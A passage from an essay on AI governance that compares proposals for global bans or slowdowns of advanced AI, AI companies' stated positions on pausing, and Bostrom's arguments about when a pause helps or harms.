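Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. Their team has published a draft treaty with help from MIRI's governance researchers. Imagining the Digital Future's January essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) also calls for an international ban on building more powerful systems. *Keep The Future Human* would allow much more. Its proposal covers only AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, and permits tools that lack at least one of those traits. In July the AI Futures Project proposed slowing research so that superintelligence arrives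 in 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

The companies have moved closer to some of these ideas without agreeing to stop. In June, Anthropic warned that without global coordination, companies and governments would face hard safety decisions under competitive pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* recounts that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that within days Anthropic said it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal the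 most important thing the company had published in a while.

Pressure from outside has also grown. In September the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety of AI, Fortune (2026) reports. An insider quoted in another Fortune (2026) article says warnings from the companies' own staff have not stopped the work because executives face commercial pressure and fear "less responsible" competitors. A law or treaty that limited every company would weaken that excuse, which is its main advantage over voluntary restraint.

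Bostrom warns that a pause could make things worse if it came too early, exempted the military, or pushed research into less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance explosively when it ended. A permanent ban would give up the benefits of AI, and a regime strict enough to enforce one could become oppressive. He prefers that the leading developer use its lead to work on safety, because this kind of delay needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, so the developer could not wait long.

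These objections are strongest against an indefinite global ban and weaker against a rule that stops the training or use of a more capable model until its developer can show that the safeguards work. Such a rule would still need inspectors and someone outside the companies to judge the evidence, but it would tie the length of the delay to progress on safety. Bostrom's own analysis of testing supports that principle, since the best policy in his analysis is to launch after good results and wait after bad ones.

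Neither this kind of rule nor the AI Futures Project's plan would give enhanced people time to take over the work. If each round took a year, ten rounds of iterated embryo selection could produce the first babies in about 2041, a year after the plan would allow superintelligence.
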